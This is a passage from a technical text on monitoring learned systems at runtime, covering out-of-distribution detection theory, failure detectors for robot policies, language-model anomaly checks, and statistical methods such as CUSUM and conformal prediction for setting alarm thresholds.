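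The theorems rule out an algorithm that is guaranteed to work in every setting, but a particular detector may still work well at a particular airport. Fang and colleagues also show that, without overlap, a suitable fully connected network can succeed if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible versions, so a guarantee that holds only with enough data has little practical value.

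A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is a more useful condition. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call a problem "far-OOD" if the two are always more than some distance $\tau$ apart. They note that nearest-neighbour detection then approaches the best possible result, provided that the inputs are bounded and the ordinary classification task is learnable. Because of the gap, a monitor that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example never accepts an unfamiliar one. As the training set grows, its examples cover more of the familiar region and false alarms become rarer.

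This can take an enormous number of examples. If the range of each feature is divided into ten parts, two features give 100 cells and ten features give ten billion. The monitor may need an example in nearly every cell that ordinary inputs reach.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the situation. Even then, a lack of overlap between the two distributions is not enough to make detection learnable. Detection becomes learnable if there is a gap between them, or if they don't overlap and one has a sufficiently smooth density. If the familiar region is also limited in size, a single sample size is enough for all situations. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

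An engineer can rarely verify these properties for inputs that nobody has collected. House numbers and photographs of animals may well be clearly separated, but a sky with a thin cable across it differs from an empty sky in only a few pixels. Fang and colleagues call such cases "near-OOD" and say it is an open theoretical question when they can be detected.

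## Watching a robot whose actions are chosen by a learned policy

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that humanoid robots running its models had picked car parts out of bins and packed them on Mercedes-Benz production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) gives a success rate of 96%, but Google has not disclosed the number of trials, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The robots' arms and hands follow a learned policy, a network that turns camera images into movements. The policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so it also takes a written instruction.

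A perception monitor checks whether a network has interpreted an image correctly, but a policy can still act wrongly when it has. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a small VLA model completed 79% of its simulated tasks, but only 6% when the experimenters changed the wording of the instructions. A perception monitor would not detect that change because it checks only images. A robot can also stall with its gripper just above a part while each video frame looks like an ordinary moment in the task.

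Errors also build up over a task. If each of 200 decisions had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of runs would contain at least one wrong decision, but real errors aren't independent. Engineers often train policies by imitation learning, in which the network copies mostly successful demonstrations. A slightly misplaced hand puts the robot in a position that the demonstrations cover poorly, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

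### Plans that conflict

Most of these policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again from a new image. Many draw each plan at random from a learned distribution, so the same image can produce different plans. A monitor can draw several at once and treat disagreement among them as a sign of trouble.

The measure of disagreement matters because two good plans can differ. Suppose that a robot has to reach around a cup, and that half of its sampled plans pass 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right. Their standard deviation is 10 cm, although both routes are fine. A policy with no clear route might scatter its plans evenly across the same 20 cm, some of them straight through the cup, and their standard deviation would be only 5.8 cm. Entropy ranks the two cases correctly. With the 20 cm divided into eight bins, the two clear routes have an entropy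 of 1 bit and the scatter has 3 bits. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a score of this kind. They draw $B$ plans of $H$ actions each, estimate the entropy $\hat E$ of the actions at each step and add up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat E\left(a^{(1)}_{t+i}, \dots, a^{(B)}_{t+i}\right).$$

A monitor can also compare each plan with the one before it. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out eight, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel that uses this overlap. It draws a batch of plans each time, because a single pair might differ only in passing the cup on different sides. It then measures the statistical distance $\hat D$ between the old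 distribution $\bar\pi$ and the new one $\tilde\pi$ over the overlap, and adds up the distances during the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\left(\bar\pi_{ik}, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions carried out between plans and $j$ is the number of comparisons so far. Sentinel raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold calibrated on successful runs, a method the next section explains.

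In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Across both conditions, the consistency check caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes. Three monitors that compared image features with those from earlier successful runs flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box.

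The consistency check is much weaker when a robot stalls or drifts steadily off course, because the robot's successive plans agree. In tests dominated by such failures, the check caught only 44% of them.

### Progress checks from video

Sentinel's other part is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. It uses the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to classify whether the robot is failing. Given only one image, GPT-4o classified every run in the box test as failing. Given video, it correctly classified 91% of the successful runs and 77% of the failed ones. Each response took 14 seconds on average, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs immediate help. Adding this check raised the detection rate for stalls and similar failures from 44% to 93%, but also raised the false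 alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

The team also tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair, with ten successful runs and ten failures. The consistency check caught eight failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Ten failures are too few to establish high coverage, because a monitor that catches only 74% of failures in the long run would still catch all ten about one time in 20.

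Judging a robot's progress on a task is still hard for newer models. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 57.4% accuracy at classifying task progress, which it says is better than competing frontier models. *FailBench* (2026) tested 13 failure detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, and links their errors to the difficulty of telling an object's general motion from physical contact. For example, a gripper holding a bracket can look almost the same on camera as a gripper just beside it.

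### Learning only from successes

A robot's failures, like hardware faults, are hard to list in advance, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained their detectors only on successful runs (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025). The best detector in their FAIL-Detect system uses a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into normally distributed noise. An observation's score is the squared length of the network's output, $\lVert Z \rVert^2$. If the output had 100 dimensions, familiar observations would score about 100, with a standard deviation of 14, so a score of 200 would strongly suggest an unfamiliar one.

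FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing gives 50%. Both results use whichever detection score did best in each setting, and an engineer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. The best detector took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's consistency check with 256 sampled plans.

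On the real robot, the team crumpled the towel, added a distracting spatula or swapped in a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set on ordinary runs, some detectors then raised false alarms on most of the successful runs.

Römer and colleagues reduce such alarms in their system, FIPER, by requiring both unfamiliar observations and high entropy in the sampled plans over a window of recent steps. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. When either sign alone was enough to raise an alarm, the monitor caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

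The same experiments show how much results depend on the settings. Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90% for their consistency check on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues ran that check on data from the same experiment and got 71%, but they averaged over ten thresholds and chose the other settings to favour early alarms.

### Reading failure from inside the policy

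The VLA model's internal features may also contain information about failure. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs to convert the features in a policy's last layer into a failure score. In a plot of one policy's features, failed runs of different tasks clustered in the same region. One example run stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot.

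The detector is meant to work on tasks it was not trained on, where vision-language-action models often succeed only 30% to 60% of the time. In simulated tests of three policies, its AUC averaged 78% on held-back tasks, against 74% for the best alternative. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 50%. The real tests used one robot arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step, but someone has to collect and label the failures.

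Results from 2026 are not clearly better on real robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and false alarms in 13% of successful attempts. For a task with only eight successes, 13% is one false alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann and colleagues, 2026) works without failure data by combining the Mahalanobis distance of last-layer features with a plan-consistency check that needs no extra samples.

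Other recent monitors predict or check the physical consequences of actions. *CheckVLA* (2026) predicts what should follow an action and compares the prediction with what happens. *ContactGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of a planned movement before the robot touches anything, while there is still time to cancel it. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the images change as they should when the robot moves. When the experimenters replayed a frozen camera view, the monitor stopped the robot safely in every trial. A monitor that judges images one at a time might miss this fault, because every image in a frozen feed can be familiar. However, *Foresight* (2026) names the computation required and the delay as obstacles to running its predictive model on board a fast-moving robot.

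### Detectors that mostly measure time

Accuracy figures for these detectors can be misleading because failed runs often continue to the time limit, while successful runs end when the robot finishes the task. A score that accumulates during a run will therefore usually end higher for failures. Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores distinguished failures mainly by their length.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured this effect on a set of simulated tasks. Successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs took 28, and step count alone separated the two perfectly. When the detectors could use only the first five steps, which every run reached, their AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.63, and none was clearly better than chance.

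A robot in service can still use elapsed time to detect failures, as *EgoOddball* (2026) notes. If packing a bracket normally takes 20 seconds, a timer can raise an alarm at 30. A detector that needs more computation is worthwhile only if it catches failures earlier than the timer or catches some the timer misses. A fair test compares runs that are still in progress at the same time after starting. *EgoOddball* also notes that SAFE cuts all runs of a task to the length of the shortest, which should keep differences in run length from affecting its results.

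Tests on real robots can have the opposite problem. In the sparse-features experiments, the operator stopped failing attempts early, so the recordings contain only about two seconds after each failure began. A detector that needs five seconds of evidence would look useless in that test.

### What a monitor changes in a thousand tasks

If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, and its monitor has coverage $c$ and flags a share $f$ of successful runs, then in 1,000 tasks

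$$\text{missed failures} = 1000(1-p)(1-c), \qquad \text{false alarms} = 1000\,p f.$$

The 96% success rate in the Mercedes-Benz trial means that 40 tasks in 1,000 fail. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports lower success rates for Gemini Robotics 2.5 on other tasks, at 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. General-purpose language models can also control robots. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

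The table applies two of FIPER's settings to these success rates and to a hypothetical rate of 61%. The sensitive setting has a coverage of 91% and flags 35% of successes. The cautious setting has a coverage of 72% and flags 16% of successes.

| Success rate | Failures without a monitor | Sensitive: missed failures | Sensitive: false alarms | Cautious: missed failures | Cautious: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
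| 96% | 40 | 4 | 336 | 11 | 154 |
| 75% | 250 | 23 | 263 | 70 | 120 |
| 61% | 390 | 35 | 214 | 109 | 98 |
| 52% | 480 | 43 | 182 | 134 | 83 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has tested FIPER on these robots. With the sensitive setting, only about one alarm in ten would be genuine at a success rate of 96%, compared with about six in ten at 61%. A better policy therefore needs a monitor with fewer false alarms, or its operators will spend most of their time on runs that would have succeeded. To let through only one failure in 1,000 tasks at a 96% success rate, the monitor would have to catch 97.5% of failures, each early enough for the fallback to work.

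### Familiar objects in misleading places

A semantic anomaly is an arrangement of familiar objects that misleads the system. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) simulated a self-driving car that drove past a billboard showing a stop sign and past a truck carrying a traffic light. The car stopped in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction or a motorway. Its detector had correctly recognised the pattern of a stop sign, so a monitor that looks for unusual pixels or low-confidence outputs may miss the problem.

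A language model can apply general knowledge about billboards and trucks, but not always correctly. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o classified the stop sign on the billboard as normal, with the explanation that it was an important safety reminder.

### A fast check and a slow one

Language models also take time to answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, deal with the delay by using two models in a system called AESOP. An object detector first lists what the camera shows. A small language model converts the list into an embedding, a vector $e_t$ that represents its meaning, and AESOP compares this with stored embeddings $e_i$ from earlier safe operation:

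$$s_t = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert\, \lVert e_t \rVert}.$$

The score is high when nothing in the store resembles the current scene. An alarm at this stage sends the scene to a larger language model, which decides whether the robot should continue or use one of several fallbacks, such as landing somewhere else.

The fast check can be more accurate than a larger model because it compares new observations with the machine's own history. On simulated driving scenes, one version caught 95% of anomalies and flagged 5% of normal scenes, while GPT-4 caught 74% and flagged 19%. That version used a perfect list of objects from the simulator. Another version worked directly from images, and its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% on routes missing from its stored history.

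While the larger model works, a planner keeps the fallbacks available. It computes one path to each landing site and makes the paths identical for the first $K$ time steps, where $K$ is the longest the model should take to answer. The drone can fly this shared part without giving up any site, usually by slowing down. In 500 simulated scenarios with an assumed delay of 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the site that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started looking for a path only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

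The guarantee covers reaching the chosen site, but the choice can be wrong. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If the fast check caught 95% of dangerous scenes and the slow model responded correctly to 89% of those, the two together would handle about 85% of dangerous scenes correctly.

The guarantee also fails if the answer takes longer than $K$. The table uses the average times that Sinha and colleagues measured with the drone's onboard computer, including requests to models in the cloud. The distances are based on the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 m/s and the car's speed of 30 m/s in the earlier braking example.

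| Model | Average time | Distance at 2.5 m/s | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (fast check) | 0.028 s | 0.07 m | 0.8 m |
| Mistral (fast check) | 0.32 s | 0.8 m | 10 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 3.1 s | 8 m | 93 m |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.9 s | 47 m | 566 m |

Both slow models took longer on average than the 1.5 seconds assumed in the simulation, though newer models may answer faster. *RC-NF* (2026) obtains a judgement from models such as GPT-5 once a second by sending requests in parallel. This makes answers more frequent, but each one can still arrive several seconds after the scene it describes.

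How much the delay matters depends on the machine. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a semantic check for an uncrewed ship that runs once every one or two seconds, including the time for a cloud model to respond. A ship moving at 5 m/s travels at most 10 metres between checks. A drone can hover while it waits. But the car in the table would travel 93 metres before GPT-3.5 Turbo answered, which is more than its 75-metre braking distance. The car would have to start braking as soon as the fast check raised an alarm, so every false alarm would slow it on the motorway.

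## Setting the alarm threshold

Most monitors turn what they measure into a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. A threshold that looks strict on a test set can be far too low in service, because the monitor checks an enormous number of healthy frames for every faulty one.

### Why almost every alarm can be false

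A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy frames, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Suppose that a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and that the monitor always catches it. In those 1,000 hours the operator gets one genuine alarm and 36,000 false ones. With $r$ faults an hour, coverage $c$ and $F$ false alarms an hour,

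$$\text{genuine share of alarms} = \frac{rc}{rc + F}.$$

Better coverage can't help, since $c$ is already 1. For half the alarms to be genuine, $F$ must fall to one in 1,000 hours, which allows one wrongly flagged frame in 36 million. False flags often come in bunches, such as when a passing shadow disturbs 20 frames in a row. The operator may therefore receive only 1,800 separate false alarms for each genuine one.

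People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare faults are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Stefan Axelsson with pointing out the problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and says it is still unclear how low a false alarm rate has to be. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019), whose detector monitors software that makes thousands of system calls a second, warns that users get used to false alarms and learn to ignore all warnings, including serious ones.

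False alarms also take the machine out of service. If each one stops a robot for 30 seconds, 36 false alarms an hour keep it idle for 18 minutes.

Many alarms can also arrive at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars were designed to treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked a person for confirmation. The spike in requests caused a backlog, some cars waited for answers on congested streets, and the company paused its service. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

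The average rate of help requests is a poor guide to staffing. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, if each car requests help once every two hours and each request takes a minute, about four operators are busy at any time. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, the fleet needs about 83 operators.

### What a false alarm may cost

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how much disruption each one causes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of a fighter jet to stop it hitting the ground. A lift door that reopens needlessly is a small nuisance, and passengers can take the stairs. Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS only because it very rarely interrupted them needlessly.

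For a robot doing repeated tasks, engineers can calculate a break-even point. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail, $B$ the average saving when an alarm catches a failure, and $K$ the average cost of a false alarm. The monitor is worth having only if it flags less than this share of successful runs:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{cB}{K}.$$

The packing robot fails in 4% of tasks, and its monitor catches 72% of failures and flags 16% of successes. If catching a failure early saves 40 seconds and a false alarm wastes 60, the break-even false-alarm rate $f^*$ is 2%, so the monitor wastes far more time than it saves. If catching each failure also prevents damage to a part, saving another 20 minutes, $f^*$ rises to 62% and the same monitor is well worth having.

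In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) derive a more detailed version of this formula and apply it to two vision-language-action models in simulation. Each alarm stopped the task and restarted it. Even an ideal detector, which caught every failure immediately, would be worth using only if it flagged no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. A real monitor that counted the steps since the arm last moved, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of successes, was worse than having no monitor. The real monitors passed the usual accuracy and timing measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, although none of them did better than never intervening. However, every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so stopping early could save only time. A failure that can injure someone justifies many more false alarms.

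### Requiring several flags

The simplest remedy is to raise an alarm only when the monitor flags at least $m$ of the last $k$ frames. If it flags each healthy frame independently with a small probability $q$, a false alarm begins when it flags the newest frame and $m-1$ of the previous $k-1$. The rate per frame is about

$$\binom{k-1}{m-1} q^m.$$

With $q = 0.001$ and a rule of three flags in five frames, the probability that a false alarm starts at any given frame is $6 \times 10^{-9}$. That is one false alarm in about 4,600 hours, compared with 36 an hour if every flag raised an alarm.

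The rule delays real alarms. A fault that causes flags on 60% of frames sets off the alarm after 5.5 frames on average, or about half a second. A subtler fault that causes flags on only 10% of frames takes 24 seconds to set it off.

The calculation also relies heavily on the assumption that false flags are independent from frame to frame. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so a monitor that wrongly flags one is likely to flag the next. Suppose that it still flags 0.1% of healthy frames overall, but that each flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 36 flags an hour then come in 3.6 runs averaging ten frames, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. The monitor therefore raises about three false alarms an hour, whereas the formula gives one in six months of continuous running.

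### The CUSUM test and its delay

Counting flags discards information because it ignores scores just below the threshold. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, described earlier for slow wear, can add up the scores themselves, measured in standard deviations above their healthy average. It subtracts an allowance $\kappa$ at each reading and raises an alarm when the sum reaches the level $h$. To detect a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, engineers set $\kappa$ to $\delta/2$. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) cites a proof that this choice gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all tests with the same false alarm rate.

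The average run length is the average number of readings between false alarms. Bourazas gives an approximation for it:

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2\kappa b} - 2\kappa b - 1}{2\kappa^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

The same formula gives the average detection delay if $\kappa - \delta$ replaces $\kappa$.

Suppose dirt on a lens raises a monitor's score by one standard deviation, and the developers will accept one false alarm per 100 hours. At 10 frames a second, the average run length must be 3.6 million frames. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the formula gives $b = \ln(1{,}800{,}000) \approx 14.4$, so $h$ is about 13.2. The average delay is $2(b-1) \approx 27$ frames, or 2.7 seconds.

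The table repeats the calculation for other false alarm rates and compares the CUSUM test with a threshold on single frames, assuming independent, normally distributed scores.

| Average time between false alarms | CUSUM level $h$ | Average CUSUM delay | Average delay with a single-frame threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.6 | 1.8 s | 82 s |
| 100 hours | 13.2 | 2.7 s | 54 minutes |
| 10,000 hours | 17.8 | 3.6 s | 41 hours |

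Each hundredfold cut in false alarms costs the CUSUM test less than a second. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain why. At a very low false alarm rate $\alpha$ per reading, the shortest possible average delay is about

$$\frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D},$$

and the CUSUM test achieves it. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different faulty scores are from healthy ones. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations it equals $\delta^2/2$. The delay therefore depends much more on the quality of the score than on the threshold. If a better score doubled the shift caused by the dirt, the average delay at one false alarm in 100 hours would fall from 2.7 seconds to 0.7.

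A delay of 2.7 seconds is fine for a lens that gets dirty over a week, but a car at 30 m/s travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. The delay also varies, with a standard deviation of about one second in this example, so a time limit that 99.5% of alarms must meet has to be well above the average delay. A single-frame threshold can be slightly faster for sudden, large changes, and engineers often run it alongside the CUSUM test. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that, at common settings, the single-reading test needs 1.02 readings on average to detect a shift of five standard deviations, and the CUSUM test needs 1.69.

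Correlated readings can also make false alarms more frequent than intended. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM test designed to average 200 readings between false alarms gave one every 38 readings when neighbouring readings had a correlation of 0.5. The usual solution is to fit a model that predicts each reading from the previous ones and run the test on the prediction errors.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution, a single-frame threshold that allows one false alarm in 100 hours lies five standard deviations above the average. A Laplace distribution with the same average and standard deviation has heavier tails, and its values exceed that threshold about 1,500 times as often.

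### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. It sets the threshold by comparing each new score with scores from frames known to be healthy. In the split version, engineers divide their healthy data in two. They use one part to train the monitor, and then run the finished monitor on the other part to get $n$ calibration scores, $S_1, \dots, S_n$. When a new frame arrives with score $S$, the monitor computes a p-value:

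$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}.$$

If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, $\hat p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when $\hat p$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$.

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, state the guarantee for a healthy frame:

$$P(\hat p \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

The proof ranks the new frame's score among the $n$ calibration scores. If the new frame comes from the same source as the calibration frames, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places, so the chance that it lands in the top $k$ is $k/(n+1)$.

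This argument works for any score, including energy scores, Mahalanobis distances and reconstruction errors. It holds only if the new frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames, meaning that every ordering of all these frames is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive frames of a video generally aren't. The monitor must also stay fixed after training. If engineers adjust it to suit the calibration frames, those frames will score lower than new ones and the guarantee no longer holds.

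### How much calibration data it takes

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which occurs when the new score is higher than every calibration score. A monitor can raise an alarm at level $\alpha$ only if

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

One false alarm per 100 hours at 10 frames a second means $\alpha = 1/3{,}600{,}000$, so the developers need about 3.6 million calibration frames. That is 100 hours of healthy driving, and a faster camera doesn't reduce the hours needed. If the monitor judges each frame separately, the developers need at least $T$ hours of calibration data to guarantee one false alarm in $T$ hours.

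Much smaller calibration sets are common in research. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) calibrated a monitor for a simulated emergency braking system with 2,040 images. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, raising an alarm whenever a single frame had the smallest possible p-value would produce about 35 alarms an hour.

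They dealt with this by combining p-values in a martingale, a running total that works like a series of fair bets against the frames being healthy. One version multiplies together a factor for each frame,

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon-1}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon \le 1.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.0005 multiplies the total $M_t$ by about 22, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the bets are fair, the chance that $M_t$ reaches $\lambda$ on healthy data is at most $1/\lambda$, however long the monitor runs. A few hundred calibration frames could therefore support a very low false alarm rate. But Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that the bound requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which a fixed calibration set doesn't ensure.

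The plain martingale also becomes slow to react after a long run of healthy data. It shrinks by about 18% per frame on such data, so after ten minutes at 10 frames a second, it would take 37 seconds of p-values of 0.0005 just to bring it back to its starting value. Practical versions restart it, limit it to a window of recent frames or feed it into a CUSUM test.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested windows and CUSUM on 200 simulated approaches to a stopped car. In 92 of them, rain became heavier than in the training images. With various settings, the monitors caught all 92, raised false alarms in at most two of the other 108, and had average detection delays of 0.6 to 1.05 seconds. The researchers searched for settings that kept the delay short and don't mention using separate runs for the search, so the results may overstate how well the monitors work. If the normal runs each lasted about seven seconds,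 like the one the paper describes, they total less than 13 minutes of driving. Cai and Koutsoukos note that correlated frames would make the martingale grow even on familiar images, and they assume that frames within a short window are close enough to exchangeable.

A control team that reviews a satellite's records once a day can instead limit the expected share of its alerts that are false. For a limit of $\alpha$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the frames or readings with the $k$ smallest p-values. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues with a limit of 20%, 18% of the alerts were false and the method found 99% of the anomalies. Rare faults still require a lot of calibration data. To flag a single faulty reading among a day's 864,000 at the same limit, the procedure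 would need a p-value of at most $0.2/864{,}000$, and so about 4.3 million calibration readings.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that scored every frame at random would satisfy it, yet at $\alpha = 1\%$ would flag only 1% of faulty frames. Proving that a monitor has high coverage requires examples of failures and a separate statistical argument.

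It also holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this is little comfort to a company that has one set and may have been unlucky. With the minimum of 3.6 million frames, the threshold is simply the highest calibration score, and the chance that the true false alarm rate is more than twice the promised one is

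$$(1 - 2\alpha)^n \approx e^{-2} \approx 14\%.$$

With ten times as much data, the threshold is the tenth-highest score and the chance falls to about 0.5%.

Bates and colleagues show that pooling makes the problem worse, because every new p-value depends on the same calibration set. When there were three times as many new observations as calibration ones, a standard test that combines many p-values had a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. They offer corrected p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these reduce coverage somewhat.

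The false-alarm rate is also an average over operating conditions. Suppose 5% of a drone's calibration frames show dusk. If its monitor flags 0.1% of healthy daylight frames and 18% of healthy dusk frames, it flags about 1% of healthy frames overall, which is the target rate. In winter, when half of the frames show dusk, it flags about 9%. Engineers can calibrate each condition separately, but they then need a full set of data for each one.

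The biggest difficulty is that the guarantee assumes new frames resemble the calibration frames, while many monitors are there to detect when they don't. When new frames differ, the alarm rate can rise or fall. Fresh snow may set off alarms on thousands of frames that the perception network reads correctly. These alarms are statistically correct because the frames are unusual, but to the operator they are false. Haze may reduce alarms if it smooths the image and lowers the anomaly score, even while it hides a lorry.

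### Weighted and adaptive thresholds

If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration frames that resemble current ones. Each frame gets the weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ is the distribution of inputs during calibration and $q$ is the distribution in service. The p-value becomes

$$\hat p_w = \frac{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S\}}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

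The share of the drone's frames taken at dusk has risen from 5% to 50%, so each dusk frame has a weight of 10 and each daylight frame about 0.53. This restores the guaranteed false alarm rate for the winter mixture of flights. But the smallest p-value for a dusk frame is now about $10/n$, so a rate of one false alarm in 100 hours requires 36 million calibration frames instead of 3.6 million.

Hennhöfer and colleagues list further limits. The weights usually have to be estimated, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. It also requires that what counts as normal in given conditions has not changed. Weighting cannot make up for conditions that are missing from the calibration data, such as snow. Estimating the weights from recent service data is also risky, because if a camera has been failing for a week, its faulty images will look typical.

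Adaptive conformal inference needs no model of the change. It adjusts the level after every frame:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the frame counted as an error and 0 if it did not. When the method predicts a quantity that someone later measures, the measurement reveals the errors. A monitor seldom gets such feedback, and if it treats every alarm as an error, it will hold its alarm rate at the target during a real fault as well. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, three alarms in a row push the level below zero, and the monitor then stays silent for nearly ten seconds whatever the camera records. Updating only on frames that a person has confirmed as healthy would avoid this, but confirmation takes time.

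The size of $\gamma$ also affects the method's efficiency on time series, according to an analysis by Zaffran and colleagues cited in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026). The same paper cites a proof by Oliveira and colleagues that ordinary split conformal prediction still works for many kinds of dependent data, with a penalty added to the error rate. For a monitor whose target is one error in 3.6 million frames, even a very small penalty could exceed the target.

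### Several monitors at once

If several monitors can each stop the machine, their false alarm rates add up. If three monitors each raise one false alarm every 100 hours, together they raise about one every 33 hours, or somewhat fewer if they tend to react to the same frames. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, three monitors wrongly rejected 16%, 15% and 7% of images individually, and 31% together.

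To get back to one false alarm in 100 hours, each monitor has to be three times as strict. This adds only about two frames to the CUSUM test's delay in the lens example, but it triples the calibration data that single-frame conformal monitors need, to 300 hours.

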